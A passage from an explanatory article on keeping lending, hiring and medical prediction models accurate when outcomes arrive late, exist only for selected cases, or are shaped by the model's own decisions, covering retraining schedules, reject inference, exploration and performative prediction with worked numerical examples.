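The researchers then used the new images only to decide which old ones to train on. For each new image, their method guesses a label, finds stored images with that true label and picks the ones that look most similar. This method was the least affected by delay, and in some settings it recovered all the lost accuracy. It works by matching the old examples to the current mix of images. If a lender began to receive more applications from young people, it could use the same idea by giving more weight to its past loans to young people. The method would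 not help if young people had become more likely to default, because the old labels would not show that.

Companies can also train on recent cases by using early signals to create temporary labels. *Mind the Gap* (Sarig, Guy and colleagues, 2025) applies this method at Meta to models that predict which users will fail to pay. The final labels arrive weeks or months after a transaction, and nonpayment patterns can change considerably in that time, so the researchers created temporary labels from signals in the period just after the transaction. This reduces the bias caused by drift but adds variance, because the temporary labels contain errors. On live traffic, the method led to a statistically significant rise in revenue, even after subtracting losses from nonpayment.

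### When a new version is worth its cost

The discussion so far has treated retraining as free, but someone has to clean the data, run the training, test the result and deal with any new faults. In *When to retrain a machine learning model*, Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025) add up the cost of a model's mistakes and the cost of each retraining, then look for the schedule with the lowest total. They express the cost of retraining as a ratio, α, where 0.7 means that retraining once costs as much as getting 70% of one period's cases wrong.

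Suppose a lender decides each month for a year whether to retrain, and each extra month of newer data lowers the error rate by at most 0.5 percentage points. Retraining halfway through the year adds six months of newer data, which lowers the error rate by at most three points for the remaining six or seven months. The total number of errors avoided is at most about 20% of one month's cases. If α is 0.7, that is too few to justify retraining, so the lender should keep the old model.

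Regol and colleagues prove that over *T* periods, the best schedule has at most *T* − √(α/*L*) retrainings, where *L* is the largest difference in error that one period of newer data can make. For the lender, this limit is 12 − √(0.7/0.005), or about 0.2, so the lender should not retrain at all. The limit is loose, since by the direct calculation even an α of 0.3 would be too high for a single retraining to be worthwhile.

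They tested a method that predicts the future accuracy of old and new models from the accuracy of past ones, and retrains only if that is likely to lower the total cost. It had the lowest cost of the practical methods on six of seven data sets. On electricity price data, the best schedule in hindsight retrained 5.6 times on average when α was 0.1 and never when it was 0.9. Their method averaged 2.5 and 0.1 retrainings, respectively. ADWIN, the drift detector from the previous section, retrained about once in both cases because it does not factor in cost.

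In these experiments, the labels for each period arrive before the next decision. The lender with the 24-month horizon would have to predict the accuracy of its next model version from versions that are at least two years old.

Simonetto, Cordy and colleagues did include delays in *On the Impact of Industrial Delays when Mitigating Distribution Drifts*. They used about 1.1 million transactions from BGL BNP Paribas, a bank in Luxembourg, covering 5.6 years. Labels arrived ten days after a transaction on average, and the bank needed another 28 days to check a new model before using it. The researchers compared 16 ways to schedule retraining, including fixed intervals and drift detectors. They measured performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for random ones.

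The best schedule had an MCC of 0.5909 when label delays were ignored and 0.5871 when they were included. This small difference matters because the paper estimates that 0.01 of MCC is worth about 3,000 transactions. Ignoring the delays overstated by up to 40% how well the schedules countered drift. It also changed which schedule was best, from one based on the Page–Hinkley detector to one based on HDDM-W. Both detectors monitor the model's errors.

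With the delays included, HDDM-W did better with 32 retrainings than the best fixed schedule with 136. If the bank could retrain only seven times or fewer, fixed intervals were best. Training on the latest 400,000 transactions was slightly better than training on all available data.

On a smaller set of electricity prices with the same delays, none of the retraining schedules beat keeping the original model, because by the time a new model was ready, its data were too old to help. When the researchers cut the total delay from 38 days to 10, schedules with at least 12 retrainings did help. For a developer in this position, faster labels or faster approval would help more than another retraining. The study does not cover delays of years, since even its loan data had a simulated label delay of ten days.

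### Judging a new version before its outcomes exist

A developer must decide whether to release a model version long before it knows the outcomes of the cases that version will handle. The most direct evidence comes from a backtest like those in the previous section. On 1 February 2026, the lender can use its new method to train a model on its records as they stood on 1 January 2024, then compare the model's predictions for January 2024 loans with their final outcomes. The test should include the lender's usual approval time, since the Luxembourg results show how misleading a test without delays can be.

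This tests the training method on 2024 applicants, but the lender wants to know how the new version will do on 2026 applicants. If the new version uses information the lender began collecting in 2025, the lender can't run the full test. Long horizons also leave few independent tests. The 13 yearly backtests on mortgages covered only one housing crisis, so the results from the crisis years depend largely on that one event.

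For recent cases, developers monitor measures that need no labels. A common one in finance is the population stability index (PSI), which compares today's distribution of scores with an earlier one. For each score band, the analyst subtracts the old share of cases from the new share and multiplies the result by the natural logarithm of the new share divided by the old. The PSI is the sum over all bands. If four bands each held 25% of applicants last year and now hold 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, the PSI is 0.23. Solozobov reports that firms typically treat a value above 0.2 as a significant shift, but that this rule of thumb has no known error rate.

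A high PSI means that the lender's applicants have changed, but the model may still predict well for the new mix, in which case retraining wastes money. A low PSI doesn't guarantee that the model still predicts well, because signals that need no labels can't detect a change in risk when the features stay the same.

According to Solozobov, large payment processors also run a new version alongside the old one before letting it make decisions. The comparison can reveal software faults and show which payments the two versions would treat differently, but the developer needs the final labels to know which version was right.

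### Choosing every version by the same early signal

Many developers will choose between versions by an early outcome, such as defaults in the first six months. Doing this even once is risky, partly because few loans default that early. Suppose a lender tries ten equally good versions on 1,000 loans each, and 2% of the loans default early on average. The luckiest version will typically have about 13 early defaults instead of 20, an apparent improvement of a third. Using more loans per version would reduce this error.

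A lender that picks the version with the fewest early defaults every month can move further each time towards borrowers who look good early, and having more loans does not solve this problem. Suppose 10% of borrowers with small savings default within 24 months, and 4% do so within the first six. Among borrowers in a declining industry, 12% default within 24 months, but only 1.2% within the first six. A lender that starts with only the small-savings borrowers will shift towards the declining industry. If each monthly version moves 2% of the loans, 48% will have moved after 24 versions. The six-month default rate of new loans will have fallen from 4% to 2.7%, while their 24-month default rate will have risen from 10% to 11%.

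Every monthly report would have shown steady progress before the first of the 24 versions had a complete set of final outcomes. The mortgage backtests suggest this danger is realistic, because their models underestimated risk more for borrowers who tended to default later.

To limit the damage, the lender can check each maturing cohort to see whether the version with the fewest early defaults also had the fewest final ones. It can also judge versions by a second measure that it never uses to train or choose them. And it can keep using one old version to decide a small random share of applications, which gives every later version the same point of comparison. Statisticians have formal methods for testing whether a short-run measure, called a surrogate, can be used in place of a long-run outcome.

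### Change control plans for medical devices

Regulators have also had to decide what evidence a new version needs. In the United States, a company that makes a significant change to an authorized medical device normally has to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again. In December 2022, Congress created an exception for changes that follow a predetermined change control plan, which the company submits with its application for the device. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the company can make the planned changes without applying again.

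The FDA's final guidance on these plans for devices that use AI, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), recommends that a plan describe the changes, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and their likely effects. The 2024 edition it replaced explains these parts in more detail. The methods must include acceptance criteria the company sets in advance, and the plan can cover models that update automatically as well as those that staff retrain by hand. Changes outside the plan generally need the usual review.

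The 2024 edition also prevents a series of small updates from gradually lowering the standard for the next device. Companies often get a device cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If the older device has a change control plan, the company must compare its own device with the version the FDA originally authorized, before any changes under the plan.

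None of the three parts of a plan specifically addresses late outcomes. Whether a company has to provide evidence on them depends on the acceptance criteria for its device, and the FDA encourages companies to discuss the necessary evidence before they apply. The FDA's examples include software that analyzes skin lesions and software that checks the position of a feeding tube on an X-ray, where other tests or experts can often confirm the result within days. A company could not confirm a new version of a ten-year heart risk model that quickly. It could set criteria based on old patient records or earlier signs of disease, but old records would reflect past treatment and earlier signs would be substitutes for the outcome.

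### Bank rules since April 2026

On 17 April 2026, American bank regulators replaced their main guidance on model risk, which dated from 2011. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, also withdrew the agency's 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models. The new guidance is not binding, and the regulators will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it. They expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

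The new text in the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* divides model checks into three parts. Experts assess whether the model's design makes sense, the bank compares its predictions with real outcomes, and staff monitor its performance as conditions change. Banks generally do these checks before they first use a model. If the need is urgent, they may use it before the checks are finished, but they should then consider safeguards such as limits on its use or closer monitoring.

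The regulators set no minimum period of outcome data and no special procedure for outcomes that take years to arrive. They let the timing and frequency of checks depend on the model's purpose, how often it changes and what data are available. A bank that updates a mortgage model every month therefore has to decide for itself how much to rely on backtests and early defaults.

The guidance does not cover generative AI or AI agents, which the regulators describe as new and rapidly evolving. In its bulletin, the OCC promises to issue a public request for information on how banks use them.

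## Outcomes seen only for the people who were selected

The new American guidance expects banks to compare a model's predictions with real outcomes. A bank can do this only for the loans it granted, because a refused loan never has a repayment outcome, however long the bank waits. Labels are called selective when an earlier decision determines which cases will ever have one. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) give other examples in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*. A court can see whether a defendant commits misconduct before trial only if it grants bail, and some health outcomes can be observed only in patients who receive treatment.

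Selective labels are closely related to survivorship bias, the error of judging a whole group by the members that lasted. The average return of investment funds open today is a poor guide to funds in general, because many of the worst have closed. Someone could look up a closed fund's past returns, but a refused loan never has a repayment record. An employer's performance ratings can have both problems, since rejected applicants never get a rating and some new employees leave before their first review.

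### Three reasons for a missing outcome

Statisticians distinguish three ways in which outcomes can go missing. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, apply them to lending:

- Outcomes are "missing completely at random" if the lender approves applicants by lottery. The approved borrowers then resemble the refused applicants, apart from chance.
- They are "missing at random", a confusing name, if recorded features explain the decision. Suppose a lender looks only at credit score and income and records both. Its borrowers have better scores than the people it refused, but among applicants with the same score and income, the two groups carry the same risk.
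- They are "missing not at random" if the decision also depends on something that affects repayment and is not in the data. For example, a loan officer phones an applicant, hears about a coming layoff and refuses the loan without recording why. Among applicants with the same score and income, the approved ones are then safer.

Reweighting is a common correction. If a lender approves one in ten applicants of a given kind, the analyst counts each approved borrower ten times. This works if the recorded features explain the decision, because the approved borrower then resembles the nine refused applicants. It fails if the loan officer picked the safest of the ten for a reason that isn't in the data, because the analyst then counts an unusually safe borrower ten times.

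Reweighting also works only if the lender has approved at least a few applicants of every kind. A lender that refuses everyone with a credit score below 600 has recorded why it refused them, but it has no low-scoring borrowers to count more heavily.

Kozodoi and colleagues point out that a lender usually can't tell from its data whether unrecorded factors affected who got a loan. Such factors can arise when staff overrule a score because of a court judgment that the model doesn't use, or when privacy rules stop a lender from using a feature that its old model relied on.

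### A model that is right about every approved group

Suppose a lender gets 10,000 applications a month, half from salaried people and half from people with irregular earnings. Loan officers approve all the salaried applicants. They phone the others and approve the 500 who have substantial savings, but they don't record the savings. Of the 4,500 people they refuse, 30% would have defaulted. The lender trains a model whose only input is the type of earnings.

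| | Applicants | Approved | Default rate among approved | Model's prediction | Default rate if all were approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salaried | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Irregular earnings | 5,000 | 500 | 6% | 6% | 27.6% |

On approved loans, the model's predictions are exactly right for both groups. Across all 10,000 applicants, it predicts a default rate of 5.5%, but the true rate is 16.3%. If the lender replaced its officers with the model and approved everyone with a predicted risk below 10%, it would approve every applicant and have about three times as many defaults as the model predicted.

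Reweighting does not reveal the problem, because the default rate is still 6% when the lender counts each of the 500 borrowers with irregular earnings ten times.

Monthly retraining doesn't help either while the officers keep making the decisions. Each month's approvals eventually add 500 labeled loans to people with irregular earnings. Chance variation in the estimated default rate falls from about 1.1 percentage points with one month of loans to 0.2 with 24 months, but the estimate stays at 6%.

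If a model is too optimistic about a group, the lender makes the loans, eventually sees the defaults and can correct the model. If the model is too pessimistic, the lender refuses the group and gets no new labels that would show the mistake. A lender that updates its model every month can repeat this mistake in every version.

Kozodoi and colleagues simulated the process for 500 rounds. In each round, a lender approved new applicants with its latest model, saw who repaid and retrained on all the loans it had approved. The model improved as loans accumulated. Even so, the default rate among the applicants it rated safest averaged six percentage points higher than among those rated safest by a model trained on every applicant's outcome. Measured on approved loans alone, this rate appeared to be 1.4%, but it was about 21%.

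The simulation kept the applicants the same throughout. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) studies the harder case in which each new model also changes the population.

Selective labels can also mislead a lender choosing between versions of a model. Kozodoi, Katsas and colleagues (2019), in *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring*, trained a set of models with different settings and ranked them on approved loans, then again on a sample that also included people the lender would normally refuse. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.013, so picking the best version on approved loans was hardly better than picking one at random.

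### Reject inference

Lenders have long tried to fill in the missing outcomes by guessing them, which they call reject inference. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Train a model on approved loans whose outcomes are known.
2. Use it to predict the risk of each refused applicant.
3. Turn the predictions into labels. The lender can label everyone above a certain risk as a default. Or it can group applicants by predicted risk and label a random share of each group as defaults, using a higher share than among approved loans because refused applicants are probably riskier. The second method is called parceling.
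4. Add the refused applicants and their inferred labels to the training data, and train a new model.

In the example, the model gives each of the 4,500 refused applicants a 6% risk. A 10% cutoff would label none of them as defaults, and parceling without raising that rate would label 270, but 1,350 would have defaulted. Multiplying the rate by five would give the correct number, but the lender couldn't work out that multiplier from its data.

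Most studies of reject inference have tested it only on approved loans, where this kind of error can't be detected. Kozodoi and colleagues had better data from Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain. Monedo had approved 39,579 applications and refused 18,047 in the usual way, and had approved another 1,967 at random. Borrowers missed at least three consecutive months of payments on 39% of the ordinary loans and 66% of the random ones.

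The researchers' own version of reject inference guesses outcomes for only some of the refused applicants. It first drops those who differ most from approved borrowers, because the model's predictions are least reliable for them, and those who are most similar, because they add little. A simple model then labels only the applicants it rates as especially safe or especially risky, assigning more defaults than repayments. A more flexible model trains on the enlarged data, and the process repeats until performance stops improving.

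The researchers compared their method with eight other corrections on the random loans. Only four of the nine, including their own, ranked better overall than ignoring the refused applicants. The default rate among the applicants a model rated safest was 23.9% when the researchers ignored refused applicants, 23.5% with reweighting and 22.1% with their method. Labeling every refused applicant as a default raised it to 31.4%.

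Changing how they evaluated a model brought a bigger improvement. Their method includes refused applicants in the test data and draws a random label for each, using the default probability from an earlier score. An applicant with a 40% risk counts as a default in about 40% of the draws. The lender measures the model's performance on approved and refused applicants together, repeats this many times with new draws and averages the results. Prati and de Faria's method for pending cases, described earlier, uses probabilities in a similar way.

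On the Monedo data, this reduced the typical error in the estimated AUC from 0.123 to 0.011, and in the estimated default rate among accepted applicants from 3.6 to 1.3 percentage points.

The researchers then estimated what each improvement was worth, assuming an average loan of $375 and a lender that loses half of what a defaulting borrower owes. Better training added $2.97 of profit per loan. Using better evaluation to decide what share of applicants to approve added $29.27, or about 8%. The size of the gap is uncertain because the two figures come from different exercises and the loan terms come from American statistics instead of Monedo's accounts. But it makes sense that evaluation matters more, because a lender that underestimates its default rate will approve too many people.

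The method depends on the earlier scores being informative about refused applicants. That was plausible at Monedo, where software made the decisions. At the lender whose officers phone applicants, refused people with irregular earnings would have scores of 6%, so the random labels would repeat the model's mistake. In simulations where staff overruled the model for unrecorded reasons, the evaluation was less accurate but still much better than testing only on approved loans.

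An older method, the Heckman model, estimates approval and default together and can allow for unrecorded reasons for a decision. In the same simulations, it beat the researchers' reject inference only when staff overruled more than 20% of decisions, and it did very badly when they overruled few. According to *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026), Crook and Banasik found in 2004 that the assumption behind reject inference holds only under narrow conditions.

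Another possible solution is a shadow variable, a recorded fact that helps predict default but had no influence of its own on the lending decision. Bücker (2026), in *The price of a weak shadow variable*, reanalyzed a published credit-scoring study and a much larger second data set, and found no usable shadow variable in either. This is unsurprising, because a lender trying to avoid defaults will use any characteristic that predicts them.

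### Hiring as exploration

Li and colleagues studied a Fortune 500 company that had outcomes only for the applicants it interviewed. They trained two models on the 2,617 people interviewed in 2016 and 2017 to predict whether an applicant would be hired if interviewed. They then simulated which of the 39,947 applications from January 2018 to April 2019 each model would have selected, allowing each model the same number of interviews as the human recruiters.

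The first model picked the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired. The second added an exploration bonus to that prediction, with a larger bonus for applicants whose features were rare in the training data. It might pick someone with an average prediction and an unusual background for an interview, because the result would improve its later predictions. This is called an upper confidence bound algorithm because it ranks people by an optimistic estimate of their chances. After every 100 applicants, the researchers updated each model with the outcomes of the people it had picked.

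| Who chose the interviewees | Black or Hispanic | Women | Estimated share hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human recruiters | 9.4% | 34% | 10% |
| Model without a bonus | 4.2% | 41% | 32% |
| Model with an exploration bonus | 24.3% | 38% | 27% |

Black and Hispanic people made up 13% of applicants. Both models would have chosen applicants much more likely to be hired than those the recruiters chose. The ordinary model would have more than halved the Black and Hispanic share of interviews, while the exploring model would have more than doubled it. Being hired is only a proxy for doing the job well.

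Many of the people the models chose had never had an interview, so their outcomes were missing. Treating these people as failures or training the models to copy the recruiters would have assumed that the recruiters were right, so the researchers handled the missing outcomes in three other ways.

Among people who got an interview and whose outcomes were known, a higher score from either model went with a higher chance of being hired. Scores from a separate model that imitated the recruiters' choices had almost no relation to hiring, or a slightly negative one. Where the imitation model and the ordinary model selected different people, the company had hired 5–8% of those the imitation model favored and 17–20% of those the ordinary model favored.

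This comparison would be unfair to the recruiters if their main skill was screening out weak applicants before the interview. The researchers therefore reweighted the interviewed applicants to resemble everyone each model would have chosen, which produced the hire rates of 32% and 27%. This method assumes that the recruiters had no important information missing from the data. That is plausible here because they never met applicants and saw mostly standardized online forms, though they could see a few details that the data lacked, such as the exact university.

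The company assigned applicants to recruiters at random, which let the researchers test that assumption. A recruiter at the 75th percentile of leniency had a pass rate 50% higher than one at the 25th. If recruiters had been using valuable unrecorded information, the people passed by strict recruiters should have done better in interviews than those passed by lenient ones. They did no better, and perhaps slightly worse.

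The random assignment also made it possible to compare borderline applicants, who got an interview only because their recruiter was lenient. The company hired 8.5% of those with above-median scores from the exploring model and 6.3% of those with lower scores. The high scorers were also more often Black or Hispanic. With the ordinary model, high scorers were again more likely to be hired, but only 4.5% were Black or Hispanic, compared with 13.9% of low scorers.

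These results suggest that the models could improve on the recruiters, but the difference among borderline applicants is only two or three percentage points. The much larger gap between 10% and 27% or 32% depends on reweighting.

The study also could not fully test how the models would learn, because a model could update only on people whom both it and the recruiters had chosen. If the exploring model picked 50 theater majors and the company had interviewed only five of them, the model learned from those five. Over the 16 months, the researchers saw no clear learning in either model and no statistically significant difference between their hire rates.

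The researchers simulated a larger change, in which the quality of Black applicants rose during 2018 until the company would have hired every one it interviewed. The exploring model soon began choosing more Black applicants and, as their successful outcomes came in, ended up choosing almost no one else. The ordinary model learned of the improvement much more slowly because it rarely chose Black applicants for interviews. When the researchers made a minority group's quality fall instead, the exploring model sharply reduced the number it chose from that group.

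A quota did not do as well, because requiring the ordinary model to match the racial mix of the applicants lowered its estimated hire rate to about 10%. Removing race, ethnicity and gender from the exploring model's data reduced the Black and Hispanic share to 14%, still above the recruiters' share, and lowered the hire rate only slightly.

An employer or lender that checks fairness only among the people it accepted can miss differences between groups. Suppose a lender approves 80% of the creditworthy applicants in one group and 40% in another. Among approved borrowers, that rate is 100% in both groups, because everyone counted got a loan. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, prove that finding no gap among accepted people does not guarantee fairness for all applicants. Filling in the missing outcomes with predictions can also distort the result,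 especially if the lender refuses more people from one group or predicts that group's outcomes less accurately.

### Patients whom doctors chose to test

In medicine, a diagnosis can depend on a test that doctors give only to some patients. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) studies models that use an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, to detect acute coronary syndrome, a group of conditions, including heart attacks, in which blood flow to the heart suddenly falls. Confirming the syndrome requires catheterization, an invasive test.

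They trained three models on emergency patients who had the test, to predict who would get a stent or bypass surgery within ten days. Among tested patients, the models had AUCs of 0.740 to 0.770, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. They then applied the models to 65,854 emergency visits in which the patient had neither catheterization nor a stress test, using major heart events in the next 30 days as the outcome. The AUCs were 0.381 to 0.478, so patients with higher scores tended to have fewer events.

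The reversal can happen even if doctors make sensible decisions. Suppose 1,000 patients have abnormal ECGs and 30% of them have the disease, while another 1,000 have normal ECGs and 10% of them have it. Doctors test 900 of the patients with abnormal ECGs and find the disease in 270, or 30%. They test only 50 of those with normal ECGs, the ones with the most worrying symptoms, and find it in 20, or 40%. A model trained on the tested patients, with the ECG as its only input, will predict higher risk for a normal ECG. Among the untested patients, 30 of the 100 with abnormal ECGs have the disease, compared with 80 of the 950 with normal ones, or about 8%.

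The researchers attribute this to some forms of the disease barely showing on an ECG. They also trained a separate model for each form on Chinese patients who had all had an invasive heart test. Among the untested emergency patients, the models for three kinds of heart attack that show relatively well on an ECG had AUCs of 0.680 to 0.709. The model for unstable angina, which can occur with a normal ECG, had an AUC of 0.310. Of the tenth of untested patients with the lowest unstable angina scores, 34.3% had a major heart event within 30 days, compared with 5.7% of the tenth with the highest scores.

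In a simulation, weighting patients by their chance of being tested left the AUC unchanged at 0.378 when that chance was calculated from the ECG alone. Weighting by the true chance, which also depended on the clinical signs that had led to the test, raised the AUC to 0.638. A model trained only on cases visible in the ECG also reached 0.638 without any weighting. A hospital could train a model this way if its records distinguish the forms of the disease.

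Heart events among untested patients are an imperfect check, since they can have causes other than a missed diagnosis. But all three original models also ranked patients worse than chance when the outcome was death within 30 days. A good result among tested patients is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe for deciding whom to test.

### Getting the missing outcomes

The most reliable solution is to accept some people at random and see what happens. The lender with 4,500 refused applicants a month could approve a random 2% of them, which is 90 people. Its model would predict about five defaults among them, but about 27 would default, give or take four. Even one month's group would be enough to show that the model was badly wrong.

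Random approvals are expensive. Under the loan terms that Kozodoi and colleagues assume, loans with a 66% default rate would lose about $80 each, or nearly $160,000 for 1,967 loans, although the lender would have made some of those loans anyway. Defaults can also harm borrowers' credit and finances. Lenders can limit both their losses and the harm to borrowers by making the random loans small. Hospitals have less room to limit harm, because catheterizing patients at random would expose healthy people to an invasive procedure.

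The outcomes of loans approved at random arrive as late as those of other loans, and the applicant population may have changed by then. A lender therefore needs to approve a small random sample of applicants in every cohort instead of a single large sample once.

Exploration can cost a lender less if it concentrates on uncertain cases. In hiring, the exploring model's estimated hire rate was 27%, against 32% for the ordinary model, which gives a rough idea of the loss from exploring. According to *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025), an insurer that always investigates the claims that look most suspicious may never arrive at accurate estimates, however many claims it checks. The paper suggests choosing claims at random, with a higher chance for those that look more suspicious.

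Long delays make exploration harder to manage. An employer learns fairly soon whether an interview led to a hire, but a lender with monthly cohorts and a 24-month horizon would make two years of exploratory loans before the first cohort's outcomes were complete. If it kept giving the same bonus to the same kind of applicant until then, it could make far more risky loans than exploration required. The bonus in Li and colleagues' model depends only on applicants' features, so a lender using that formula could reduce the bonus for similar applicants as soon as it made a loan. It would still have to wait for the outcomes to update its prediction of the group's risk.

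Comparing lenient and strict decision-makers provides information about rejected cases without extra approvals. In 2017, Lakkaraju and colleagues used disagreement among decision-makers to narrow the range of these cases' possible outcomes, as *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* explains. The approach works best if cases go to decision-makers at random and if strict and lenient decision-makers would rank the cases in a similar order. It provides little information about people whom even the most lenient decision-maker would reject, and a company that uses one model for every decision has no differences between decision-makers to study.

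Frequent updates can replace some of that variation. Successive versions of a model accept somewhat different people, so an applicant whom the current version refuses may resemble someone an earlier version accepted. Valdrighi and colleagues calculate their weights from everyone accepted by any version so far, and their algorithm encourages exploration to make the weights more stable. Combining versions assumes that similar people still carry the same risk, which may be untrue if the older loans predate a recession.

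If none of these options is available, a lender can at least calculate a range for the default rate. Of the 5,000 applicants with irregular earnings, 30 are known to have defaulted and 4,500 have no outcome, so without further assumptions the group's default rate could be anywhere from 0.6% to 90.6%. If the lender assumes that refused applicants are between one and six times as risky as approved ones, the range narrows to 6–33%. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) recommends reporting such ranges, using knowledge of the field to limit how much selected and unselected people are assumed to differ.

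Some decisions can be made even when the range is wide. Liu and colleagues show that, for certain measures of accuracy and fairness, one can sometimes find a single alternative algorithm that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. The lender cannot decide from its range, because irregular earners would be profitable at 6% and probably not at 33%. The 90 random loans would show which figure is closer.

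## Decisions that change the outcomes a model learns from

Approving some applicants at random fills in missing outcomes, but it doesn't correct recorded outcomes that the lender changed, such as defaults that its high interest rates helped to cause. Collecting data on more of these loans doesn't help either, because every similar borrower was also charged the high rate.

### An alarm that works and a forecast that comes true

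Suppose a hospital's model flags 100 of the 1,000 patients it scores each month as likely to deteriorate within two days. Without early treatment, 40 of the flagged patients would deteriorate, and so would 20 of the other 900. Doctors treat every flagged patient early, which prevents 30 of the 40 cases. The hospital's records then show only 10 of the flagged patients deteriorating. The model's precision seems to have dropped from 40% to 10% and its recall from 67% to 33%, although it still flags the same patients.

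If the hospital retrains on these records, the new version will predict a 10% risk for patients of this kind. If doctors act only on risks above 20%, they will stop giving these patients early treatment, 40 in 100 will deteriorate, and the next version will predict 40% again. The versions will alternate between 40% and 10%, and these patients will miss early treatment under every other version.

A forecast can also cause the outcome it predicts. When a patient remains in a coma after a cardiac arrest, doctors and families have to decide whether to continue life support. Suppose 100 such patients have weak reflexes and 100 have stronger ones. With continued treatment, 15 of the patients with weak reflexes and 30 of the others would recover. A model that ranks patients by reflexes alone would have an AUC of 0.61. If doctors end life support for everyone with weak reflexes because of the model's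 low forecast, none of them recovers, and the AUC rises to 0.79. The model looks more accurate because 15 people who would have recovered died instead. A retrained version would predict no chance of recovery for such patients, and no later outcome would contradict it.

### When repeated retraining settles

Economists have studied forecasts that change their own outcomes for almost a century, as Hardt (2026) notes in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, turned the idea into a theory of machine learning. They write D(θ) for the distribution of cases that appears when a model with parameters θ is in use. Retraining is then a repeated step:

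θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimizes the average of ℓ(Z; θ) over cases Z drawn from D(θₜ)

ℓ is the loss, the penalty for a wrong prediction. Each version is the best fit to the data its predecessor helped to produce. A model is "performatively stable" if retraining on the data it helped to produce gives the same model.

Whether the versions settle depends on three quantities:

- ε, the sensitivity, is the most that the data can shift when the parameters change by one unit.
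- β, the smoothness, is the most that the slope of the loss can change when the data or the parameters change by one unit.
- γ, the strong convexity, measures how sharply the loss curves upward around its lowest point.

If two models are a distance of 1 apart, the data that result from using them differ by at most ε. This difference changes the slope of the loss by at most εβ and moves the best-fitting parameters by at most εβ/γ. Each round of retraining therefore multiplies the distance between models by at most εβ/γ. If ε < γ/β, that factor is below one, and repeated retraining converges to a single stable model from any starting point.

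Suppose a lender sets interest rates by predicted risk. At the lowest interest rate, 6% of a certain group of borrowers default, and each percentage point of predicted risk raises the interest rate enough to add 0.4 points to the default rate. The first model learns from loans at the lowest interest rate and predicts 6%. When loans are priced on that prediction, 8.4% of borrowers default, so the next version predicts 8.4%, and the one after that predicts 9.4%. The predictions climb towards 10%, where they match the outcomes. With squared-error loss, β and γ are equal, so the condition is ε < 1, and here ε is 0.4. If each point of predicted risk added 1.2 points to the default rate instead, the predictions would go from 6% to 13.2% to 21.8% and keep rising.

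The hospital's alarm fails the condition because doctors act at a cutoff. Raising a prediction from 19.9% to 20.1% lowers the share of patients who deteriorate from 40% to 10%. No finite ε bounds a jump at a cutoff, and no stable prediction exists. Perdomo and colleagues give a similar example in which retraining alternates forever, and they prove that retraining can fail to converge if any one of their assumptions does not hold. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, repeats that warning. Neural networks generally violate one of these assumptions because their loss is not strongly convex.

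The versions settle more easily when outside influences also shape the data. According to *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026), the limit on ε doubles if those influences always carry at least half the weight.

Hardt shows that a developer can also stabilize predictions under strong feedback by penalizing large ones. With squared error, a penalty of size δ divides each new prediction by 1 + δ. For the lender whose predictions kept rising, a δ of 0.5 would make them settle at 20%. But a prediction of 20% would lead to a default rate of 30%, so the settled predictions would be far too low. If the feedback is equally strong for everyone, Hardt guarantees that the settled predictions for different borrowers will be proportional to their underlying risks, which preserves the ranking. Unequal feedback can change the ranking. For example, if two groups both default at 6% on the lowest rate,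 but the feedback is 0.2 for one and 0.4 for the other, their predictions would settle at 7.5% and 10% without a penalty.

The same paper shows how to measure the strength of the feedback using three successive versions of the model. The lender's predictions rose by 2.4 points and then by 0.96. Dividing 0.96 by 2.4 gives a feedback strength of 0.4, which the lender can use to calculate both the underlying 6% and the stable 10%. The method fails if the underlying risk or the feedback changes between versions.

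### Why a stable model can be a bad one

A model is stable when its predictions fit the outcomes they help to produce. The lender's stable model correctly predicts 10%, but the lender's pricing causes 4 of those 10 percentage points. The forecast that gives patients with weak reflexes no chance of recovery is also stable and accurate.

A stable model can even have the highest possible loss. Perdomo and colleagues had shown that stable and best models lie close together if the loss is not very sensitive to changes in the data. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, construct a case where that bound is too loose to rule anything out. In an example with simple numbers, the model is a single number θ, the data take the value z = 0.75θ, and the loss is θ²/2 − θz. Retraining sets the new θ equal to z, which minimizes the loss on the latest data, so the versions run 1,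 0.75, 0.56 and on towards 0. The condition for settling holds, since ε = 0.75 is less than γ/β = 1. Yet each version's loss once it is in use is −0.25θ², which rises from −0.25 to −0.14 to −0.08 and on towards 0, the highest value it can take.

A developer who knows how people react to predictions could instead choose the model with the lowest loss on the data it produces, but that model can exaggerate. *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables* (Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues, 2025) analyzes predictions that pull outcomes towards themselves, as a placebo effect might. Suppose 70% of patients respond to a drug, and a doctor's forecast moves that rate 30% of the way towards the forecast. A forecast of 70% is exactly right and leaves the rate unchanged. Under the paper's formula, the forecast with the lowest squared error is 85%, which raises the response rate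 to 74.5%. That forecast is 10.5 points too high, but it scores better than 70% because outcomes are easier to predict when the response rate is nearer to 100%.

### Labels from an older version

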